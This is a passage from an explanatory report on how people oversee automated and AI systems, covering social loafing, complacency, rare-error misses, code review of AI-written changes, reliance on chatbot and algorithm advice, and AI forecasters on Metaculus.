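It also cannot show that sharing the work was the cause. Unlike the other group, the group with the robot had a partner and also saw marks that had always been right. People might search unmarked areas less carefully just because the marks had been reliable, even if they had sole responsibility for the result. A third group with the marks but no partner would have helped to separate the two explanations. In *Robotic helpers leave humans switched off*, a summary for the British Psychological Society, Reynolds (2023) treats the result as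 loafing without raising this alternative.

The finding is also statistically fragile, resting on five defects and about 20 people in each group. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test. That is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction, but a two-sided test would roughly double the p-value. In an earlier study that Cymek and colleagues describe, people worked alone, with a human partner or with a robot to fill gift bags with cotton balls. The numbers of bags and mistakes did not differ between these conditions, although participants tended to report less effort when working with the robot.

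The robot would still have helped the factory. If people kept its 19 correct marks in the last block and added the 3.3 defects they found themselves, person and robot together found about 22 of the 24 defects, or 93%, compared with about 80% for people working alone over the whole experiment. The catch rate fell while the overall result improved, as in the invented example of the 1,000 claims.

### Chatbots and AI labels

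Studies of software teammates give mixed results. In a series of experiments, Elshan and colleagues (*Idle Minds*, 2025) found that an AI's effect on loafing depended on how present the AI seemed and how confident people were in their own knowledge. Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks (*Generative AI as a Teammate*, 2026) had seven groups of four people generate and evaluate ideas in an online chat with help from a chatbot. Some participants left work to the chatbot, but most used it to extend and refine their own ideas, and the paper concludes that AI does not inherently increase loafing. That conclusion is reasonable for those seven groups, but the study is weak evidence against loafing in general, because a sample of 28 people could easily fail to reveal an effect as large as the average in the 1993 meta-analysis.

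A much larger experiment tested whether people contribute less when they believe an AI did the earlier work. In *When AI Does the Work*, a preregistered study, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) surveyed 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. Respondents rated three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. The researchers told some respondents that the slogans came from a marketing professional and told others that the same slogans came from AI marketing software. At the end, they invited everyone to suggest a slogan of their own.

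About 26% of respondents did so. The AI label lowered that share by 3.4 percentage points, or 13% of the average. Nearly all of the effect came from the Netherlands, where the share fell by about 4.4 points, compared with 0.5 in the United States. The difference between the countries could be due to chance. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, a summary by the same researchers, describes the effects as similar in both countries and mistakenly calls the 13% fall an increase.

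Ordinary loafing does not explain this result very well. People usually loaf more when a co-worker is good, but these respondents rated the slogans less creative and less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. Nikolova and colleagues suggest that people see less point in adding something of their own once a machine has done the creative part. Respondents who saw the AI label did find the task slightly less meaningful, by about 0.07 standard deviations.

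Other experiments have found the opposite. In a 2025 experiment by Abel and Johnson, described by Nikolova and colleagues, people read the start of a short story and could do some typing to read the rest. Among those who chose to continue, people who believed that an AI had written the story typed about 19% more words. PsyPost's *Artificial confidence* reports a study in which people were more willing to write their own story after reading one labelled as AI-written, apparently because they felt more confident that they could do better.

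None of these experiments had people look for errors in an AI's work, so they provide little evidence about the catch rate. The slogan experiment is closer to the choice volunteers on public platforms face about whether to contribute at all.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose an alert reviewer misses 20% of the errors in a report. The company adds a second reviewer, and both now relax a little because they know that someone else is checking. Each of them misses 30%. If m is the share that each reviewer misses and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

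m² + r × m(1 − m)

With a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both reviewers miss an error is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195, or 19.5%. One alert reviewer missed 20%, so the company pays for twice as many reviewers to catch half a percentage point more of the errors.

The table shows how much of the damage comes from slackening and how much from the overlap in what the reviewers miss.

| Share of errors that both reviewers miss | Misses unrelated | Correlation of 0.5 |
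|---|---|---|
| Each misses 20% | 4% | 12% |
| Each misses 30% | 9% | 19.5% |

If the company assumes its two reviewers are alert and independent, it expects 4% of errors to get through, but nearly five times as many do. If the reviewers were only less alert, or only less independent, the pair would still be clearly better than one alert reviewer.

The slackening assumed here is milder than what Cymek measured in 2018, when people who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures. At that rate, a reviewer who used to catch 80% of errors would catch 60%. But the assumed correlation of 0.5 between reviewers' misses is probably too high for people who work separately. The averages from Cymek's first mammogram-like experiment, in which inspectors could not see each other's marks, imply a correlation of about 0.07. At that level, two reviewers who each miss 30% of errors would together miss about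 10%, half as many as one alert reviewer. The correlation could be much higher if both reviewers read the same AI's list of errors before they start.

Hiring a third reviewer of the same kind helps less when reviewers tend to miss the same things. Under a standard model of correlated errors (the beta-binomial), a third reviewer would cut the share that everyone misses from 19.5% to about 15%. If the misses were unrelated, the share missed by all three would be 2.7%.

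That calculation also assumes that adding a third reviewer doesn't make the first two relax further. In their chemical-plant study, Cymek and colleagues describe a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) showing that if each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%, a crew of two or three is more reliable than one person, but larger crews lose that advantage and eventually do worse. For example, a reviewer might catch 90% of errors alone, with each added colleague lowering everyone's catch rate by 13.5 percentage points. Even if their misses are unrelated, two reviewers would then catch 94.5% of errors, three 94.9%, four 93.5% and five 89.3%, slightly less than one reviewer alone.

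## Why do attentive reviewers miss errors in reliable systems?

A reviewer who wants to find errors, and who hasn't left the job to a colleague, can still miss them. Researchers who study how people work with machines explain this in three steps. A run of correct outputs makes the reviewer less likely to expect an error. The reviewer's attention then shifts to other work, such as a second task or a full inbox. When the reviewer does look at the output, they may read every line without noticing the error.

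### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Engineers met this problem in process plants and cockpits long before current AI. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) pointed out that companies automate a process because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check the machine's work. Citing earlier experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch something for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Some plants tried to force attention by making operators log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators who only watch also lose the skills they would need to step in. The most successful systems, which seldom need a human, may therefore require the most spending on training.

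Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either low or high, for some people and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than the others were. Since some of them had a routine that was always poor, the effect seems to come from constant reliability as much as from high reliability.

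When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. This fits the second step of the explanation, in which other work draws attention away. But the sessions lasted about as long as Bainbridge thought anyone could keep watching, so people might have caught fewer failures over a full shift.

High reliability also seems to make errors easier to miss. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people found more of a system's failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task manually.

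Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treats complacency as a problem of attention. Both experts and novices showed it, and simple practice did not remove it. The review also covers cases of the third step, in which people looked at readings that contradicted the machine and followed the machine anyway. The students who inspected circuit boards after a robot, and missed defects in areas they had uncovered, may be another example.

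### Rare errors are easier to miss

Rare errors are hard to catch even for someone with nothing else to do. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools among overlapping objects, a task resembling X-ray baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

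Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar effect in a hospital (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013). Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read only these 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

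Part of the effect is a reasonable response to the odds. Suppose each item gives a reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is, and faulty items look more suspicious than sound ones by three standard deviations on average. Let p be the share of items that are faulty. To be right as often as possible, the reviewer should flag an item only if its appearance is at least this many times as likely for a faulty item as for a sound one:

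(1 − p) / p

When half the items are faulty, the ratio of sound to faulty items is 1 and the reviewer misses about 7% of the faults. When 1% are faulty, the ratio is 99 and the reviewer misses about 51%, because nearly everything that looks mildly suspicious is sound. People in the 2005 experiment missed a smaller share than that. A 2007 follow-up by Wolfe and colleagues supports this account, since it found that rarity made people more reluctant to report a target but no worse at telling targets from other objects. But in oversight, a missed error often does much more harm than a false alarm, so a reviewer should flag items well below the threshold this ratio sets.

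If the miss rates from 2005 applied to an AI's outputs, reviewers checking 1,000 outputs would miss 16 of the 100 errors from a system that errs 10% of the time, and three of the ten errors from a system that errs 1% of the time. They would catch a smaller share of the more reliable system's errors (70% instead of 84%), but far fewer errors would get through.

It is uncertain how well those rates carry over to reviewers. People in search experiments spend seconds on an image and know what they are looking for, whereas a reviewer may spend an hour on a report without knowing what form an error will take. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff, 2007) found that the effect disappeared in a simpler task when people could take back an answer. Some misses in such experiments may therefore be hasty key presses that people would have corrected if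 they could.

### A coding agent with hidden defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied these lapses with current AI in *Looks Fine to Me*. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One said they checked the system's work at the start, then handed the task over after deciding it was "doing a good job". Another began checking again after the AI cited an article that did not exist. Several recognised their lapses only when something went wrong.

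The researchers then gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each, to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's first attempt was correct. In two others, it contained a silent defect, which the supplied tests did not detect. In the remaining two, a defect made the tests fail, and a comment explained the problem. Participants had to get the tests to pass before moving on. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality.

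One of the silent defects made a billing program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures, as expected when a failed test blocks progress. Bainbridge had recommended in 1983 that automatic systems should fail obviously. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). The share ranged from 8% for one task to 75% for the billing program, and from 17% among the six beginners to 57% among the seven advanced programmers.

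Nearly everyone did some checking of their own. The table shows how far they got.

| What participants did | Silent defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without such targeted checks. The largest drop is between the first two rows. In 23 cases, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases, they had the evidence on screen but didn't see what it meant. These five are the experiment's closest examples of looking without processing.

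Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was right. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left a silent defect in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they did not. They also spent almost twice as long on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair itself.

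Eye movements did not reliably distinguish successful checks from failed ones. Across all the silent-defect tasks, people's eyes came to rest less often per minute when they fixed the defect, but the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other showed the opposite pattern. Heart and breathing measures showed no reliable difference either. Successful participants spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so a manager who judged reviewers by keyboard activity could easily misjudge them.

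One result fits the first step of the explanation. After three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions had been wrong, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely than before to do extra checks, but they recognised the defect more often. One participant said the results suggested "a trap in the questions". Practice may also have helped.

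A visible failure may also make people briefly more alert. Participants fixed half of the silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the drop may not appear in a larger sample. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after the visible failure in a round.

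The experiment cannot test how a long record of success affects reviewers, because two-thirds of the agent's first attempts were wrong. It also had no group that reviewed the same code without believing an AI had written it. Participants seem to have missed many errors simply because they did not know what to test. Even fully alert reviewers might have that problem, and rare errors would make it worse.

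### Checking figures that an AI has extracted

A larger experiment varied the AI's record directly. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse-gas figures in tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a value that the researchers had prepared but presented as an AI's reading of the table, and marked the value as correct or incorrect. The first three values were all correct for half the workers and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then saw the same seven tables, four of them with a wrong value.

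The AI's early record made no meaningful difference to how many errors people caught in the last seven tables. This is evidence against a lasting first impression, but only weak evidence against complacency. Three correct answers are a short record, and the AI then got most of the remaining seven tables wrong. Even the participants for whom the AI started well saw four errors in ten tables, so errors were far more common than in the conditions where people miss rare ones.

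Requiring extra work had a small effect. Beck and colleagues asked some participants to supply the correct value whenever they marked one as wrong, and these participants marked fewer values. They let more of the AI's errors through, apparently deliberately to save effort, but they also wrongly marked fewer correct values. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no measurable effect.

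The kind of error mattered much more. People caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Careful proofreading can find a misplaced digit, but it can't find a figure that breaks a definition, because that figure looks just like a correct one. Detection rates for the hidden defects in the programming tasks varied similarly.

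People with a less favourable view of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall. The researchers had measured these attitudes a week earlier, but for fewer than half of the participants. They could not assign attitudes at random, so other differences between participants may explain the gap. The experiment also had no group that read the tables without the AI's values, so we cannot tell how many of these errors people would have made on their own.

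### Code review in a company that doubled its output

Programmers normally submit each change to a shared codebase as a pull request, which a colleague can comment on, approve or reject. The resulting records make software companies one of the few places where researchers can study years of checking in detail. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 they had doubled it, and the company had labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

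| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| With human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Despite these figures, the reviewers were not doing less. The number of pull requests had risen 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold. If the shares in the table apply to those totals, humans commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, so the average reviewer commented on slightly more of them. Meanwhile, about nine times as many pull requests received no human review. The company had produced more code than its reviewers could read, and it began sending some through AI review and automatic approval.

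Reviewers also did not seem to approve AI-written code without scrutiny. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. The labelled changes may have been more complex, so this comparison cannot show how AI authorship itself affects reviewers. But overload explains the company's figures at least as well as complacency does.

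Public projects show a similar concentration of unreviewed work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 AI-related code repositories on GitHub. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use had a formal review by another person, a share that stayed level from early 2024. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific users account for it. Among "fleet operators", who automate especially heavily, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

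*On Autopilot?* (2026) also found that most open-source pull requests written by a person together with an AI closed without an explicit review. Newcomers' AI-assisted changes went through faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members. The pattern was reversed for changes written by people alone. However, newcomers may have used AI for smaller or safer changes.

Less human review does not necessarily let more errors through. He and colleagues looked for signs of missed errors in reverts, changes that undo an earlier change. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company, and a developer's own share did not rise after they began using AI.

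The steady share of reverts counts against a collapse of review. Suppose 1,000 changes contain 50 serious bugs, reviewers catch 30, and the company later reverts a quarter of the bugs that get through. It would make five reverts. If review caught nothing, it would make 12 or 13, and a rise that large would be hard to miss in a dataset of 196,212 pull requests. The steady share is weaker evidence about the human reviewers, because the automated reviews may have caught bugs that people no longer caught.

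Reverts also leave out many of the errors that matter for the catch rate. A team usually reverts a change because someone soon notices it broke something. A billing program that ignores refunds could run for months before a customer complained, and the team might then fix it with a new change instead of a revert. He and colleagues note that reverts miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems, and that a growing volume of changes dilutes the share that are reverted.

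Bug fixes per developer rose an estimated 2.6-fold, faster than the 1.8-fold rise in all pull requests. There were no records of when each bug first appeared, so the increase could reflect developers clearing old defects or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison did not track whether the fix touched the same files.

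## When do people follow AI advice, and when do they ignore it?

A reviewer who has checked an output still has to decide what to do when the AI disagrees. For numerical estimates, psychologists measure the outcome with the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the whole distance:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

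Suppose a reviewer estimates that a report contains 20 errors, the AI estimates 40, and the reviewer settles on 26. The weight the reviewer gave the AI's estimate is (26 − 20)/(40 − 20) = 0.3. It would be 0 if the reviewer had ignored the AI and 1 if the reviewer had adopted its figure.

When advice comes from one other person who knows about as much as the recipient, it is usually best for the recipient to move about halfway toward it, because the two people's errors partly cancel. According to Logg and colleagues, people typically move only 30% to 35% of the way toward the advice.

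### Appreciation and aversion

In their experiments on algorithm appreciation, Logg and colleagues gave everyone the same advice, an average of earlier participants' estimates. They could therefore truthfully tell some people that it came from other people and the rest that it came from an algorithm.

| Task | Participants | Weight of advice from "people" | Weight of advice from "an algorithm" |
|---|---|---|---|
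| Guess someone's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Forecast songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict how much one stranger would like another | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the third experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to give the algorithm less weight.

Even so, participants moved less than halfway towards the algorithm's answer in all three tasks. In a further experiment with 671 people, some learned that the algorithm's estimate drew on the guesses of 314 others. An average of that many guesses deserves nearly full weight, but these participants gave it a weight of 0.34, meaning they moved about a third of the way towards it.

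Dietvorst and colleagues ran experiments on algorithm aversion with 2,367 people. In the first, 361 people used application data to predict how well business students had done. They had to choose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or on a statistical model's. Before choosing, some saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results. On average, the model was off by about 23 percentiles and people by about 27.

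Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it, even if they had also seen it outperform them. Their confidence in the model averaged about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.1 among those who hadn't seen it perform. Seeing their own, larger errors did not reliably lower their confidence in themselves. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model's errors were half as large as people's, and when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts.

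These findings are compatible because Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that when people in the aversion experiments had not seen how the model performed, they either preferred it or were indifferent. The aversion experiments therefore show how people react to errors they have seen, although other researchers often cite them as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms.

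People's choices also depend on whose judgment the algorithm would replace. Logg and colleagues repeated one of the aversion tasks with 403 people, without showing them any past performance. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own estimate.

Expertise makes people less willing to take advice from both humans and algorithms. Logg and colleagues compared 70 professionals in US national security with 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to either kind of advice, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of members of the public who had received the algorithm's advice. The accuracy comparison used only three forecasts, so it is weak evidence that experts are generally less accurate when they ignore algorithms.

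The type of task affects which adviser people say they want. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) found that people preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. But these preferences did not predict whether or how people used the advice.

The two sets of experiments also differed in how much participants had to commit to the advice. Logg's participants usually recorded an estimate first and could then move part of the way towards the advice. Dietvorst's had to accept or reject the model outright before making the forecasts that counted towards their bonus. A follow-up, *Overcoming algorithm aversion*, found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

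### Chatbots that give wrong answers

People who use a chatbot often ask it before they have formed an answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested what happens when people do this, using seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

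In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

These averages include the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened the chat. If they solved those as often as people working alone did, they solved only about 19% of the puzzles on which they consulted a faulty chatbot.

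When people consulted the chatbot, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But the 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. The experiment didn't record what people would have answered before they saw the chatbot's response, so we can't tell how many changed their minds. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. These figures also can't distinguish people who stopped thinking from people who considered the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing.

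Access to the chatbot still raised average accuracy, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. If people responded the same way at other error rates, they would gain on average from any chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time. People with access were also more confident (77%, compared with 65% for those without), and their confidence did not reliably fall when they received more wrong answers.

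In a second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy with and without the chatbot. A third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether motivation would help. Half received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
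| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Rejected a wrong answer after consulting it | 20.0% | 42.3% |

Shaw and Nave conclude that bonuses and feedback reduce cognitive surrender. When given both, people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers twice as often, but they also became much better at solving the puzzles alone. The chatbot's wrong answers lowered their accuracy by about 12 percentage points without the bonus and feedback, and by 19 points with them. In both cases, people kept roughly 72% of their unaided accuracy. By this measure, the bonus and feedback improved their reasoning but did not make them more resistant to the chatbot. The unaided figures are less certain than the others because they come from a single puzzle per person.

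According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw and Nave argue that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Their evidence from seven puzzles is too narrow to establish such a broad claim, especially since the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people already found tempting. Less tempting mistakes might have misled fewer people.

These results depend on people choosing to consult the AI, which they seem to do more often than they expect. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied AI use on simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, among 2,691 people. One group said they would want AI help on 33% of the tasks, but a separate group given the choice used it on 47%. People expected AI to save an average of 56 seconds per task, but it saved about eight, a saving that could be due to chance. On the easier tasks, using AI took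 longer than working alone. People assigned to use AI on two tasks chose it for 44.5% of later ones, compared with 27.7% for people who had started without it.

### Advice from several AIs

A reviewer can also ask several AIs and see whether they agree. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 260 people in Japan make 50 predictions each. Depending on the task, these were about whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone wanted a second date. Participants recorded an answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was a simple statistical model, with an explanation written by GPT-4o. The models were right 70% of the time, and participants' first answers were right 64% of the time.

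Three AIs helped people more than one did in the income and dating tasks, by three or four percentage points. Five AIs did not reliably help more than one in any task. The table shows how often people in the three-AI groups changed their first answer when most of the AIs disagreed with it.

| Task | Majority right, all three agree | Majority right, one dissents | Majority wrong, all three agree | Majority wrong, one dissents |
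|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

Agreement among the AIs made people roughly twice as likely to abandon correct answers. In two of the three tasks, people yielded to a unanimous panel slightly more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this partly to conformity. Some participants described feeling pushed by the majority, while others said they treated the majority view as evidence. Following a unanimous panel can be sensible, because if the AIs' errors had been unrelated, unanimous verdicts would have been right 93% of the time and split verdicts 70%. The study also didn't randomly assign whether panels agreed, so the unanimous cases may have differed from the split ones in other ways.

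Having a single AI dissent does not clearly help people use advice better. When one of five AIs dissented in the reoffending task, people switched to the majority's answer less often (38% instead of 67%), but they also rejected more good advice. When they had initially disagreed with the majority, their final answers were correct 37% of the time with a dissenter and 67% without one. When the five AIs split three to two, advice did not improve accuracy in any task. In a test with another 88 people, giving the AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone made no measurable difference to accuracy or reliance.

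The AIs in each panel had learned from the same 500 cases, so their errors probably overlapped and their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. The same problem can arise with a single AI if it drew on information the reviewer already has.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect means treating two sources as independent when they share information. Suppose a reviewer initially gives a claim a 50% chance of being true. The reviewer then reads a newspaper article that supports the claim and is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. An interview contradicts the claim and is six times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The odds that the claim is true are now 4 to 6, which is a 40% chance, so the reviewer rejects it.

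The reviewer then consults an AI that has read only the same article. The AI correctly reports that, given the article, the claim has an 80% chance of being true. This gives the reviewer no new evidence, so the reviewer should stay at 40%. But a reviewer who treats the AI's view as separate evidence counts the article twice and the interview only once. This multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 6, and raises the probability to 73%. The reviewer then accepts the claim, even though neither the reviewer nor the AI has misread anything.

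Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out when this mistake makes advice harmful. In their model, a person estimates a quantity, and the overlap is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. If the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI improves the person's estimates on average. If it is above one half, the AI helps only when

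AI's information > (background information + person's own information) × (2 × overlap − 1)

The model measures information by precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. Suppose background knowledge and the person's own information each have a precision of 1, and the person already has two-thirds of the AI's information. The AI's information then helps only if its precision is above 2 × 1/3, or about 0.67. Below that, the harm from double-counting outweighs the benefit of the new information.

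A much stronger AI, above about 1.11 units in this example, is more accurate alone than the person using its advice. The assisted person does better than both the AI alone and the unaided person only between 0.67 and 1.11 units. Someone who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse than the AI alone or than they would without the advice.

The model assumes that people otherwise give the AI as much weight as its accuracy deserves. Logg's participants gave good advice too little weight, which could partly offset double-counting. If the reviewer in the example had discounted the AI's view and multiplied the odds by only 1.4, the probability would have risen to 48%, and the reviewer would still have rejected the claim.

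### Too little weight on average, too much on the errors

An AI adviser does not automatically displace human judgment. People often move only a third of the way towards good advice, and they may abandon a useful algorithm after seeing it err. The fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' study also gave the AI too little weight. In Tsuchiya and Baba's task on predicting reoffending, people whose first answer was wrong rejected correct advice from a single AI 64% of the time.

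But people can rely too little on an AI in general and still rely on it too much when it is wrong. Suppose a reviewer always gives the AI's estimate a weight of one third. The true figure is 100 and the reviewer's first estimate is 130. If the AI's estimate is 100, the reviewer moves to 120 and should have moved further. If the AI's estimate is 190, the reviewer moves to 150, and the error grows from 30 to 50. A weight of one third is too low on average if the AI is usually right, but giving the AI any weight in the second case makes the reviewer's estimate worse.

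Giving the AI more weight across the board would help in the first case and hurt in the second. To improve in both, the reviewer has to tell good advice from bad. Participants who saw a single AI in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment were not very good at this:

| Task | Switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one | Switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 59% | 51% |
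| Reoffending | 36% | 27% |
| Dating | 42% | 44% |

Each row comes from fewer than 31 people whose behaviour varied widely, so the small differences between the columns are uncertain. Even the lowest rate of harmful switching, 27%, would matter for oversight. If a reviewer would catch 70 of an AI's 100 errors alone but gives up 27% of those correct judgments after seeing its advice, the reviewer would catch 51. At the income task's rate, the reviewer would catch about 34.

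Giving AI advice only partial weight also protects a group's independence less than one might expect. If the 25 people in the earlier example gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.34 instead of moving halfway towards it, the correlation between their errors would still rise from 0 to about 0.21, and they would count as only about four independent judges.

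## What happens to a forecasting crowd when AI joins it?

Forecasting platforms are a good place to check whether AI advice harms a real crowd, because they record every forecast and nearly every question eventually gets an answer. On Metaculus, people estimate the probability of events such as a company filing to go public by a certain date. The site combines their forecasts into a Community Prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts.

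The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is

(forecast − outcome)²

A forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between the probability it gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose one person gives an event a 50% chance, another gives it 90%, and it happens. They score 0.25 and 0.01, or 0.13 on average. The average of their forecasts is 70%, which scores 0.09. The score of the average forecast is always lower than the average of the individual scores by exactly the variance of the forecasts, which is 0.04 here.

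Suppose both people see an AI's forecast of 65% and adopt it. Each now scores about 0.12, slightly better than their previous average of 0.13. But the crowd's score worsens from 0.09 to 0.12, because the two forecasts no longer differ. If the AI's forecast had been 75%, both the individuals and the crowd would have improved.

### Seeing other people's estimates

Psychologists studied this problem in human crowds before AI forecasters existed. In 2011, Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut, Frank Schweitzer and Dirk Helbing had 144 people answer factual questions five times each. Between rounds, some saw the others' estimates or the average of them. Their answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the crowd's combined estimate did not improve. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* points out that when a crowd starts out biased, people end up bunched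 around the wrong value, which can look like agreement.

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) found in experiments that social influence can also make crowds more accurate when people see the estimates of a few others and everyone has equal influence. People whose first estimates were accurate tended to change them less, so the crowd moved towards them. When one central person influenced everybody, the crowd's estimate was more likely to get worse. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 people and found that the effect depends on how the first estimates are distributed as well as on how centralised the influence is.

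An AI that everyone consults is in the position of the central person. Whether it helps the crowd depends largely on how its accuracy compares with the crowd's.

### How good AI forecasters are

Between January and April 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions in a Metaculus tournament. Ten professional forecasters, whom the site selects for their track records, answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus compared the professionals' combined forecasts with those of ten bots that had done best on the other questions. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bots scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025, bots had scored −20.03.

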